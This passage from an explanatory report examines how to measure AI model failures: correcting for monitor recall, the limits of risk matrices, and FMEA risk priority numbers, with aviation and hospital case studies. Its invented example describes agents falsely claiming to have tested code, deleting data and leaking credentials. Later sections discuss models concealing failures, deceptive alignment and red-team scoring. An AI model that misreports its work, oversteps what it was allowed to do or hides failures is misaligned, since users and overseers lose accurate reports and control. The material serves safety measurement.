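An analyst who can't estimate recall well can still work out how far it would have to fall to cancel the improvement. For unwanted deletions (class B), the flagged count fell from 200 to 80, so recall would have to be 60% lower for the newer model than for the older one. Judging whether such a fall is plausible is often easier than estimating recall itself.

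### When better monitoring makes a model look worse

Better detection can also make a newer model look worse when it is not. In the invented example, flagged credential leaks rose from 2 to 6 per 100,000 tasks. If the monitor caught 30% of the older model's leaks and an improved monitor caught 90% of the newer one's, both models leaked credentials about 6.7 times per 100,000 tasks.

Reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, nearly all birds, show this effect over a long period. Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, studied voluntary reports to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At airports certified for passenger service, the reported strike rate was 3.2 times as high in 2004–2008 as in 1990–1994. But records that airlines and airports kept independently suggest that only about 20% of strikes reached the FAA's database in the 1990s, and Dolbeer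 estimates that 39% did in 2004–2008. On these figures, recall almost doubled, and the real strike rate rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level.

That figure is rough because the two estimates of recall come from different methods. The 39% estimate is based on the assumption that 27 selected airports, which reported strikes more thoroughly, had the same real strike rate as the rest. According to Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), a later report by Dolbeer put the share for the same years at 42%, which would lower the real rise to about 1.5 times.

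The rate of strikes that damaged an aircraft did not rise significantly at these airports between 1990 and 2008. People probably report damaging strikes more consistently than harmless ones, so the rate of damaging strikes may be a better measure of the trend. The *share* of reported strikes that do damage is much less reliable. Dolbeer, Begier and colleagues report in *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2023* that this share fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2023, but more reports of harmless strikes would lower it even if damage were just as common. Similarly, an AI monitor that starts catching more minor failures will lower the average severity of flagged failures without preventing any severe ones.

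Better reporting can also be a convenient excuse for a rise in recorded failures. Between 2009 and 2010, reported errors in which US air traffic controllers let aircraft get too close rose by 53%, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed most of the rise to better reporting. Auditors at the US Department of Transportation disagreed in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013). At the centres that guide high-altitude flights, which had used automatic detection for years, errors had risen by 39%, from 353 to 489. Another 147 of the additional errors were landings that the FAA had previously allowed under a waiver and then reclassified as errors.

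Excluding those landings, errors at all other facilities rose by 42%, barely more than at the centres with long-standing detection. This suggests that better reporting explains much less of the rise than the FAA claimed. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the auditors also mention improved tools for replaying radar and voice recordings, which may have helped the centres find more errors too.

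AI developers can make a similar check by running the old monitor alongside the new one. If the old monitor also flags more failures in the newer model, better monitoring is unlikely to explain the whole increase. They can also run the new monitor on stored sessions from the older model, although this won't correct for one model's failures being easier to notice than the other's.

Judging organisations by their raw incident counts gives them a reason to notice fewer incidents. The auditors recall that managers at a Dallas/Fort Worth air traffic facility deliberately misclassified controllers' errors to reduce the number they reported. In health care, *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* warns that staff may report more incidents when a hospital's safety culture improves, which could lead managers to abandon a programme that works. An AI developer that improves its monitoring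 and publishes the results could likewise appear worse than a competitor that doesn't monitor for failures.

### Whether a hidden failure is worse in itself

Suppose two agents each claim to have tested some code when they haven't, and the code happens to work. One user immediately notices that the claim is false and ignores it, while the other never finds out. If only harm matters, these failures are equally bad, because neither caused any. On this view, failures that are hard to notice are usually worse, but only because they last longer, spread further and go unrepaired.

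As with reversibility, adding a penalty for poor detectability would count the same harm twice if the estimate of expected harm already includes these effects.

Nobody can learn from a hidden failure, so it is likely to happen again. An analyst should add the harm from those later failures to the estimate if the failure rate doesn't already include them.

Deception is a harder case because many people think that deceiving someone is wrong even if nothing bad comes of it. For them, a failure is worse in itself if the model conceals it, but not if it is hard to notice merely because the logs are poor. Concealment is also evidence about propensity, since a model that hides a harmless failure may hide a harmful one later. Someone studying propensity should therefore treat concealment as a separate class of failure with its own rate, instead of raising the severity of everything that is hard to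 notice.

The recall correction is needed whichever view one takes, but it must use the graders' recall, not users' chance of noticing a failure. A grader who can read the test logs may catch nearly every false claim that a user would have believed. The failure count would then need almost no correction, even though each of those claims could do a lot of harm.

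## Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood band and severity band. It leaves out detectability, and it reflects reversibility only if the definitions of the severity bands include it. But it needs very little information, since anyone who can put a failure class in roughly the right row and column can read off how urgent it is.

### Building a matrix

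MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard whose four severity categories appeared earlier, combines them with five levels of likelihood. Slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, show the result:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
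| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard defines each likelihood level in words, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. According to NDIA, a remote event is unlikely but possible in the life of one item, while people can reasonably expect it to happen across a fleet. The same distinction matters for AI models because some users run far more tasks than others. A model that leaks credentials six times per 100,000 tasks is a remote danger to someone who gives it 100 tasks a year, but a company that runs 10 million tasks a month would have about 600 leaks a month. An analyst therefore has to say whether the likelihood is per task or across all use.

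The standard's main table contains no numerical probabilities, but an appendix gives examples. The U.S. Air Force (2014) lets its programme offices add numbers suited to their own systems, provided the numbers fit the verbal definitions. People who apply the matrix therefore have some freedom to decide where one probability band ends and the next begins.

### The invented example in bands

Suppose a company uses tenfold bands for the failure rate per task. Frequent means above 1%, probable 0.1 to 1%, occasional 0.01 to 0.1%, remote 0.001 to 0.01%, and improbable below 0.001%. Under its own severity definitions, false claims of success are negligible, unwanted deletions marginal and credential leaks catastrophic.

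| Failure class | Severity | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false claims | Negligible | 10%, frequent: Medium | 5%, frequent: Medium |
| B: deletions | Marginal | 0.2%, probable: Serious | 0.08%, occasional: Medium |
| C: leaks | Catastrophic | 0.002%, remote: Serious | 0.006%, remote: Serious |

One class drops a level and none rises, so the newer model looks better. The matrix doesn't show that leaks have tripled, or that false claims have halved, because neither change crosses a boundary.

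Suppose the company puts the boundary between remote and occasional at 0.005% instead of 0.01%. Leaks move from remote to occasional, and their risk level rises from Serious to High. Deletions still drop a level, so the result is mixed. If the company refuses to use any model with a High risk, it will keep the older one.

If the company halves the other three boundaries as well, all the bands are still tenfold, but deletions no longer change band. Leaks still rise to High, and the newer model simply looks worse. As long as each boundary is a tenth of the one above it, the verdict depends entirely on where the company puts the top one:

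| Boundary between frequent and probable | Deletions | Leaks | Verdict on the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.6% | Serious for both | Serious to High | Worse |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | Serious for both | Serious for both | No change |
| 0.8% to 2% | Serious to Medium | Serious for both | Better |

A company could reasonably choose 0.5% or 1%, and the two choices give opposite verdicts on the same failures.

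### What a consistent matrix must look like

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined when the levels in a matrix agree with the underlying risk, defined as likelihood multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a detailed exposition, sets out his three conditions, in which red marks the highest level, green the lowest and yellow anything between:

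- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot take a hazard straight from green to red.
- *Consistent colouring*: hazards of equal risk get the same colour, at least when that colour is red or green.

The last condition needs an exception for yellow because no grid can satisfy it fully. A hazard keeps the same risk if its likelihood halves while its severity doubles, so a line through all hazards of equal risk slopes downwards across the matrix. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so such lines always cut through cells.

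Lines of equal risk also limit how the cells can be coloured. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, one of these lines would cross that edge. Some hazards in the green cell would lie above the line and some in the red cell below it, so some green hazards would be riskier than some red ones. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge in a consistent matrix, which means it needs at least three colours.

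Cox's other results concern matrices whose bands are equally wide and start at zero. In these matrices, a line of equal and sufficiently low risk passes through the green corner cell and every other cell in the bottom row and left column, so none of these cells can be red. The other two conditions make them all green and rule out red in the next row and column. With three colours, this leaves only one possible three-by-three matrix, with a single red cell in the top right corner, and one four-by-four matrix, with four red cells there.

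Such a matrix would be useless for the invented example, because the lowest of four equal likelihood bands runs from 0 to 25%. All three failure classes would be green for both models, however much damage a leak did. Tenfold bands avoid this problem. The part of the theorem that assumes equal bands doesn't cover them, but the rule that red must not touch green still applies, because lines of equal risk slope downwards on any scale. MIL-STD-882E's matrix follows this rule, since no High cell shares an edge with a Low one.

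### Range compression and ranking errors

Weak consistency guarantees only that every risk in the top level is larger than every risk in the bottom level. With the tenfold bands above and MIL-STD-882E's dollar thresholds, the smallest High risk is an average loss of $1,000 per task (0.01% of $10 million), and every Low risk is below $100 (0.1% of $100,000). But a failure that costs $50,000 and happens in 20% of tasks is rated only Medium, even though its average loss of $10,000 per task is ten times the smallest High risk.

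Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an earlier version of the military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but the first is rated Medium because the severity of each spill is negligible, and the second is rated High because the severity is at least marginal. Yet the leak rated Medium loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the one rated High. A risk matrix can underrate an AI model's frequent minor failures in the same way.

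Cox describes a related problem, *range compression*, in which very different risks get identical ratings. If a cell covers a tenfold range of probability and a tenfold range of severity, two hazards in it can differ in risk almost a hundredfold. The highest severity category may have no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of a review of matrices in petroleum engineering, describes a scale whose highest category begins at $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout, would get the same score as a loss of $20 million.

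Because of such overlaps, Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. The figure depends on the matrix and on how the hazards are distributed, but a rough calculation for MIL-STD-882E gives a similar result. With the bands and thresholds used here, any High or Serious risk is greater than any Low one, but no other pair of levels is reliably ordered. If hazards were spread evenly over the 20 cells, nine of which are High or Serious and three Low, the levels would correctly order 2 × 9/20 × 3/20 = 13.5% of pairs.

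### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most serious criticism concerns hazards that are rarer the more severe they are. For these, he says, matrices can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, outline his proof. It uses a two-by-two matrix in which a hazard is Low if its frequency and severity are both low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. Frequency falls in a straight line as severity rises:

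frequency = z − severity

Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, the bands meet at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so it is rated Low, and its risk (severity times frequency) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so it is rated Medium, but its risk is 0.035. Among these hazards, every Low one has a risk above 0.125 and every Medium one has a risk below it. Someone who used the matrix to pick the greater of a Low and a Medium risk would always be wrong, while someone who picked at random would be right half the time.

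AI failures probably meet Cox's condition. In Wang's tests of factual errors, for example, the two models compared earlier both made grave errors much less often than milder ones. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the same pattern in many fields, because people have already worked to make the gravest hazards rare. AI developers presumably do this too.

But even when severity and frequency are negatively correlated, a matrix ranks hazards wrongly only if the rarer hazard's extra severity fails to make up for its lower frequency. In the invented example, the matrix puts the older model's leaks (Serious) above its false claims (Medium). That order is correct if an average leak does more than 5,000 times as much harm as an average false claim, because the model makes 5,000 false claims for every leak. For the newer model, the threshold is about 833 times. The severity bands can't establish a gap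 that large, because under MIL-STD-882E's thresholds a catastrophic loss may be only about 100 times a negligible one.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data, tenfold frequency bands and severity values they assigned by judgment. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Yet every infection rated Medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated Low. Range compression was severe, since the largest Low risk was a thousand times the smallest. No infection reached the two highest levels, so the study could not test that part of the matrix.

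The researchers found a ranking error only after creating artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these hazards were rated Medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real infection rated Low had a risk of 10 on the same curve. The study confirms that Cox's problem can arise with realistic figures, but suggests that it may be less common in practice than his proof implies.

### Arbitrary scores and confused readers

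Many organisations also put a number in each cell, usually by multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score. The petroleum review, by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, shows that the resulting order can be arbitrary. They searched an industry database for papers on risk matrices published in 2000 or later, and kept 30 that recommended matrices as best practice and contained distinct worked examples. Most of these papers assigned colours inconsistently, for instance by marking some cells red even though they were less risky than yellow ones.

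In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher score meant a greater risk, and in the other five it meant a smaller one. The choice of direction can change how hazards rank. On scales from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, a hazard with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5, and one with likelihood 3 and severity 2 scores 6, so the second ranks as worse. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the same hazards score 5 and 12, and the first ranks as worse because a lower score now means a greater risk. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold showed the same effect in a drilling example, where reversing the scale changed whether severe losses took priority over preventing a blowout.

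The reviewers also varied the width of the bands. In all but one of the arrangements that JPT describes, the priorities depended on the width, and a small change in it could reorder them substantially. The invented example has the same instability, though it uses no scores.

Even a well-designed matrix is useful only if people can read it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. The experiments used the format of the UK National Risk Register, a government list of dangers to the country. Each likelihood band in that format represents probabilities five times as high as the band below.

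In the first experiment, 1,426 people learned about hypothetical flood risks from one of four displays and then answered 18 questions comparing risks. On average, they got 7.6 right with a standard matrix, 7.2 with a matrix with square cells, 7.2 with a short text, and 7.75 with a matrix whose cells grew towards the most dangerous corner. Only the last design did significantly better than the text, by about half a question.

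The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also compared two ways of labelling the bands. The researchers told everyone that each band stood for a fivefold increase, but some participants saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Those who saw the labels up to 625 averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. They still did better when the researchers left out the questions they could answer by reading the labels.

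People who see steps numbered 1 to 5 seem to forget that each step multiplies the risk. Most participants had little experience with matrices, and professionals may do better. But more than 40% of answers were still wrong with the improved labels, which is a reason for caution when a developer publishes a matrix for ordinary users.

### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot, a risk specialist who helped build software for making risk matrices, defends them in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017). He argues that the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating. For instance, two engineers who rate credential leaks as "remote" and "occasional" may discover that one is thinking of a single customer and the other of all customers. Matrices also work when hard data are scarce, and Talbot stresses that they should inform decisions rather than determine them.

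Talbot also claims that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards. This goes too far, because anyone who knows the rate and average cost of each failure class can multiply the two and compare any pair of classes, as accurately as the data allow. But nobody knows the costs of many AI failures, and a matrix is then a reasonable way to decide which to investigate first.

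Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments built into them, not abandoning them. Talbot quotes Cox's view that they are too widespread and convenient for people to stop using them. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning them entirely. Krisper would instead replace them with numerical estimates with stated uncertainty.

One of those built-in judgments is how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that colours don't represent risk unless they come from the decision maker. This is a practical problem for AI, where a developer may choose the colours and a hospital or bank may have to deal with the failures. The petroleum reviewers looked for published studies showing that matrices lead to better decisions and found none, so the benefits Talbot describes are plausible but largely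 untested.

### Measuring change

Even the defenders of risk matrices mostly have in mind ranking a list of hazards at one time. An error by a factor of three often does little harm there, because the hazards may differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Between two successive models, a factor of three may be the whole difference. One of Krisper's requirements for a good measure is that it should double when the risk doubles, but a matrix level stays the same until the risk crosses a boundary, then jumps. If boundaries could fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, tenfold bands would hide a tripling about half the time, yet with a boundary at 0.1%, a drop from 0.101% to 0.099% would count as a change of band.

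Narrower bands would hide fewer changes. If each band spanned a factor of two, any tripling of a rate would cross at least one boundary, but covering rates from 0.001% to 100% would take 17 bands. Comparing the rates themselves would be simpler.

A matrix also can't show whether a model has improved overall when one failure class improves and another gets worse. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning from ISO, the international standards body, that risk levels can't be added up, because no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. In the invented example, the first banding showed an overall change only because no class rose. Once leaks rose to High and deletions fell to Medium, the matrix couldn't show which change mattered more.

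Using a matrix to track progress may also distort what developers work on. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the flood-risk experiments, found that people favour actions that move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people are the most prone to this. Under the original bands, a developer could move deletions from Serious to Medium by cutting them from 0.11% to 0.09%. Cutting leaks from 0.009% to 0.002% would prevent seven catastrophic failures per 100,000 tasks, but leaks would still be rated Serious.

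Talbot uses matrices to show change by drawing arrows from a hazard's past rating to its current one. Arrows drawn from cell to cell would not show the tripling of leaks, because the old and new leak rates fall in the same cell. An analyst could show it by plotting each failure class at its exact rate, but the information would then come from the rates. The coloured cells would add only the company's view of which risks need attention.

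## Risk priority numbers

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one. Its ratings include detectability, which a risk matrix leaves out. Aerospace and car engineers use FMEA widely, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s.

### How the analysis works

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps. A team from several professions chooses a high-risk process and draws a flowchart of it. For each step, the team lists what could go wrong, why, and with what effects. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number* (RPN):

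RPN = S × O × D

The team uses the RPNs to decide which failures need attention first, then recommends ways to reduce or eliminate them.

The detection score (D) is easy to misread. A high D means that a failure is *hard* to detect, as Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) explain in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*. All three scores therefore rise as things get worse, and the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000.

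*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) gives typical scales for product design. Severity runs from 1 for no effect to 10 for a sudden, hazardous failure, and occurrence runs from almost never to almost certain. The detection score, D, is 1 if engineers have proven ways to find the flaw while the product is still a concept, and 10 if they know of no way to find it.

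On this scale, D measures whether engineers will find a flaw before the product ships, while in the hospital version it measures whether anyone will notice a failure when it happens. The two can differ greatly for an AI model, because a developer's tests may catch failures that users would miss.

### Scoring the invented example

Here D measures how hard it is to notice a failure in use. Suppose a company gives false claims of success a severity of 2, unwanted deletions 6 and credential leaks 9. To get O, it numbers the risk matrix's likelihood bands from 1 (improbable) to 5 (frequent) and doubles each number. It gives false claims a D of 5, deletions 3 and leaks 8, but raises the D for leaks to 9 for the newer model, whose reasoning reveals less about them.

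| Failure class | Older model: S × O × D | RPN | Newer model: S × O × D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false claims | 2 × 10 × 5 | 100 | 2 × 10 × 5 | 100 |
| B: deletions | 6 × 8 × 3 | 144 | 6 × 6 × 3 | 108 |
| C: leaks | 9 × 4 × 8 | 288 | 9 × 4 × 9 | 324 |
| Sum | | 532 | | 532 |

The sums are equal, so by that measure the newer model is neither better nor worse. But the highest RPN rises from 288 to 324, so a company that judges a model by its worst failure class would prefer the older one.

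Leaks have tripled, but the occurrence score (O) stays at 4 because both models' leak rates fall in the remote band. The RPN for leaks rises only because they have become harder to notice. If the company set the upper limit of the remote band at 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the newer model's O would rise to 6 and its RPN for leaks would rise to 486.

As Franceschini and Galetto describe it, FMEA is for deciding the order in which designers should examine failure modes, the individual ways a product can fail. It was never meant to produce a total. A total also depends on how finely the team divides its list of failure modes. Suppose 60% of each model's leaks involve passwords and 40% involve access keys, and the team lists these separately. The older model's access-key leaks are rare enough to count as improbable, so they add 144 to its total. The newer model's still count as remote and add 324.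 The older model's total becomes 676 and the newer model's 856, so the newer model now looks much worse, although neither model has changed.

### Objections to multiplying the scores

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) calls RPNs "utter and complete nonsense" because multiplication requires a ratio scale and the scores are ordinal. In the invented example, deletions would still rank between false claims and leaks if their severity score were 5 or 7 instead of 6. With a 5, the totals are 508 for the older model and 514 for the newer one. With a 7, they are 556 and 550. Which model looks better therefore depends on the choice between two equally valid scores.

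The RPN also does not rise in proportion to the risk. In an example from Ciani and colleagues, raising O from 4 to 5 means that a failure happens twice as often, but with S at 3 and D at 5, the RPN rises by only 25%, from 60 to 75.

Shebl and colleagues describe several numerical objections John Bowles has made to the method. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and the highest three are 1,000, 900 and 810. These gaps don't matter much for ranking, since 120 levels are plenty for most lists, but they mislead anyone who reads the RPN as a quantity. Wheeler notes that 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores fall below an RPN of 360, even though 360 looks fairly low on a scale that ends at 1,000.

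A more serious problem is that failures with the same RPN can differ greatly in severity. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, compares a defect with S = 10, O = 8 and D = 3 to one with S = 3, O = 8 and D = 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer, while the second can cause only minor annoyance. Sometimes the milder failure even has the higher RPN. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British study of lung radiotherapy, unnecessary coaching of a patient's breathing had a severity of 5 and an RPN of 400. Overriding a failed check of the radiation dose had a severity of 9 and an RPN of 360.

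Experienced users already guarded against this. Quality Digest points out that the car industry's earlier method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A company following that rule would investigate credential leaks in both models, but it could not use the rule to determine which model was better.

Bowles also objects that a one-point change has unequal effects. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if O and D are both 8, but only 24 if O is 3 and D is 8. This would be correct if the scores were measured quantities, since extra damage per failure causes more total harm when failures are common. When the scores are based on judgment, multiplying them also magnifies disagreements between the people who assign them. In the newer model, one more point of severity adds 50 to the RPN for false claims but only 36 to the RPN for leaks.

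The formula also gives the three factors equal importance. If better monitoring cut D for the newer model's leaks from 9 to 3, their RPN would fall to 108, the same as for deletions. That score would be reasonable if the monitor stopped leaks before they happened, but far too low if it only reported them afterwards.

### Evidence from hospitals

Most of the evidence on whether FMEA works comes from health care. In 2009, two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, reports that independent teams like these reached different conclusions about which failures could occur and how severe they would be.

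Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' results with other evidence. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists on the wards found the same main steps that the teams had mapped. But staff had reported 22 relevant incidents over three years, and nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure.

The scores didn't match the incident reports either. Staff had rated the reported incidents as causing no harm or minor harm, but the teams gave most of the corresponding failures a severity between 5 and 7. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the people reporting incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores.

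This is weaker evidence against FMEA than it may seem. Only 13 incidents matched failures on the teams' lists, so the study could have missed a real correlation. Hospital staff don't report every incident, which makes failures look rarer than they are. The severity ratings also measured different things. As Shebl and colleagues suggest, staff reported what had happened to a patient, while the teams may have imagined the worst that could happen. But incomplete reporting doesn't excuse the gaps in the teams' lists, because the teams overlooked a kind of failure that their own hospitals had recorded repeatedly.

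Individual raters also disagree. In the lung radiotherapy study, scores for 17 of the 34 failure modes differed by more than five points on at least one scale before the team met to settle them. *Real-time gated proton therapy*, a study of another form of radiotherapy, found that individual RPNs in one group of raters reached 320, although no failure averaged more than 207.

When team members score a failure differently, they can average their scores or discuss them until they agree. Ashley and Armitage (2010) compared these procedures in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* and, according to a summary of the study, found that averaging and discussion produce different scores and priorities. Some teams don't record how far they disagreed. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently and the team discussed the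 differences until it agreed, but nobody analysed how large the differences had been.

Even small disagreements between raters can affect the invented example. If raters differ by one point either way on the severity and detection of the older model's leaks, the RPN could range from 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 to 10 × 4 × 9 = 360, which includes the newer model's 324. Having a single team score both models together would avoid some of the problem, because a team that scored leaks harshly would do so for both. The team could still be wrong about whether leaks had become harder to notice.

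### Ranking without arithmetic

The car industry has moved away from the RPN. AIAG (2008), an American industry group, suggested in its FMEA manual that companies not use the RPN as their primary measure of risk. In 2019, AIAG and VDA, the German car makers' association, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called *Action Priority* (VDA QMC, 2023).

Action Priority comes from a lookup table in which AIAG and VDA (2019) sort all 1,000 combinations of S, O and D into High, Medium and Low, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that a team must act on a High rating and should act on a Medium one. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software guide, adds that for a High rating the team may instead document why its existing controls are acceptable.

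Credential leaks have a severity of 9, an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 8 or 9, so Action Priority rates them High for both models. That rating is appropriate for deciding what to fix. But it cannot show that leaks have tripled and become harder to notice, because there is no level above High. Action Priority is in effect a risk matrix with a third dimension, so it has the same problem of range compression.

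Wheeler proposes a three-digit code instead. A team scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, writes the digits in that order, and ranks the codes from highest to lowest, so occurrence and detection only break ties. This avoids arithmetic on ordinal scores, but a small difference in severity outweighs any difference in the other two scores. A commenter on Wheeler's article, who assumes scores up to 9, asks whether a failure coded 811 is riskier than one coded 799. The first is slightly more severe but very rare and easy to detect, while the second is common and hard to detect. Applied to models, a strict severity-first rule would rank one additional leak as worse than any number of additional deletions.

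Franceschini and Galetto keep the ordinal scores but let a team decide how important each factor is. If the team rates all three as equally important, their method ranks each failure by its lowest score. They apply it to a cooling fan whose motor can vibrate (S = 5, O = 5, D = 4) or be mounted at the wrong angle (S = 6, O = 6, D = 3). Mounting has the higher RPN, at 108 against 100, but their method ranks vibration first because its lowest score is 4 rather than 3. In the invented example, both models have lowest scores of 2 for false claims, 3 for deletions and 4 for leaks, so this method shows no change.

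### Adding the scores instead

The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, includes an alternative that adds S, O and D. Ciani and colleagues explain that it is for factors measurable on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed amount. Adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Every one-point change has the same effect on the total, and the totals run from 3 to 30 without gaps. However, many more combinations of scores share a result than when the scores are multiplied, with up to 75 giving the same total.

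In the invented example, a two-point increase in O means a tenfold increase in frequency, so each point multiplies frequency by about 3.2. If the company defined severity and detection the same way, a leak would be about 3,200 times as bad as a false claim.

| Failure class | Older model: S + O + D | Newer model: S + O + D |
|---|---|---|
| A: false claims | 17 | 17 |
| B: deletions | 17 | 15 |
| C: leaks | 21 | 22 |

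The company must convert these logarithmic scores back into quantities before adding them across failure classes. A difference of four points is a factor of 100, so the older model's leaks count for 100 times as much as its false claims. After conversion, the newer model's total is about three times the older model's. Adding the unconverted scores down the columns would instead show a slight improvement, from 55 for the older model to 54 for the newer one. Converting the scores is sound only if the severity and detection scores are logarithmic, and a team that scores by impression has no reason to assume that they are.

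A weighted sum gives each factor a different importance. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use one to score failures found by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. One model writes the tests, and another judges the responses. The judge rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, blast radius (how widely the damage could spread) and reproducibility, and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. The default formula is:

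risk = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

A score of at least 4.2 gives a failure the highest priority, with further cutoffs at 3.2 and 2.0. A response that isn't a failure scores zero.

A very low score on one factor pulls down a product, but in a weighted sum, high scores on other factors can make up for it. If the judge is fully confident, a failure of the greatest severity with the lowest blast radius and reproducibility scores 3.2. A failure of the lowest severity with the highest blast radius and reproducibility scores 3.6 and ranks higher. This ranking might suit a company worried about widespread nuisance, but not one worried about rare disasters. Zhang and colleagues let users change the weights for this reason.

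Adding confidence to the other scores works poorly. Doubt about whether a failure occurred should reduce the expected damage from a grave failure more than from a trivial one, but the sum subtracts the same amount from both. If a failure scores 1 on all three scales and the judge is certain it occurred, the total is 1.8, and 1.0 of that comes from confidence. Weighted sums also require the steps on each scale to be equal, so ordinal scores are still a problem.

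Zhang and colleagues tested seven models from different companies rather than successive generations of one model. They found that judges agreed well on whether a failure had occurred but less well on its risk score. They warn that their tests concentrate on known weaknesses, so the results don't show how often failures happen in real use.

### FMEA for AI systems

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists FMECA among methods that are rare or entirely new in AI. FMECA is a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are. Researchers have since used the method mostly to organise failures and decide which to handle first.

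*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes "AI-FMEA", which links each kind of failure to its typical causes, observable signals and possible controls. It covers people and organisations as well as models, so it includes failures such as staff trusting automated output too readily. Boston and colleagues adapted FMEA to sort the failures their monitoring system finds in AI agents. Their risk score combines severity, probability and exposure, with exposure replacing detection. This seems sensible for failures the monitor has caught, but the score cannot account for those the monitor misses.

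In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the method to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not. They trace it to training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and its detectability as extremely low, and conclude that the resulting extreme criticality score justifies significant investment.

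The RPN formula does not support that conclusion. "Extremely low" detection means a D of 10, so with S = 10 and O = 2 the RPN is 200, lower than the score for credential leaks in the invented example. With O = 1 it is 100, the same as for false claims of success. An analyst who misread the detection scale and entered a D of 1 would get 20 or 10. Deceptive alignment may well still deserve the investment because of its severity.

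*BenchRisk* applies similar methods to benchmarks. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users. Each of these failure modes has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and its risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. BenchRisk has no detection score. A benchmark earns points for each precaution that lowers a risk. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

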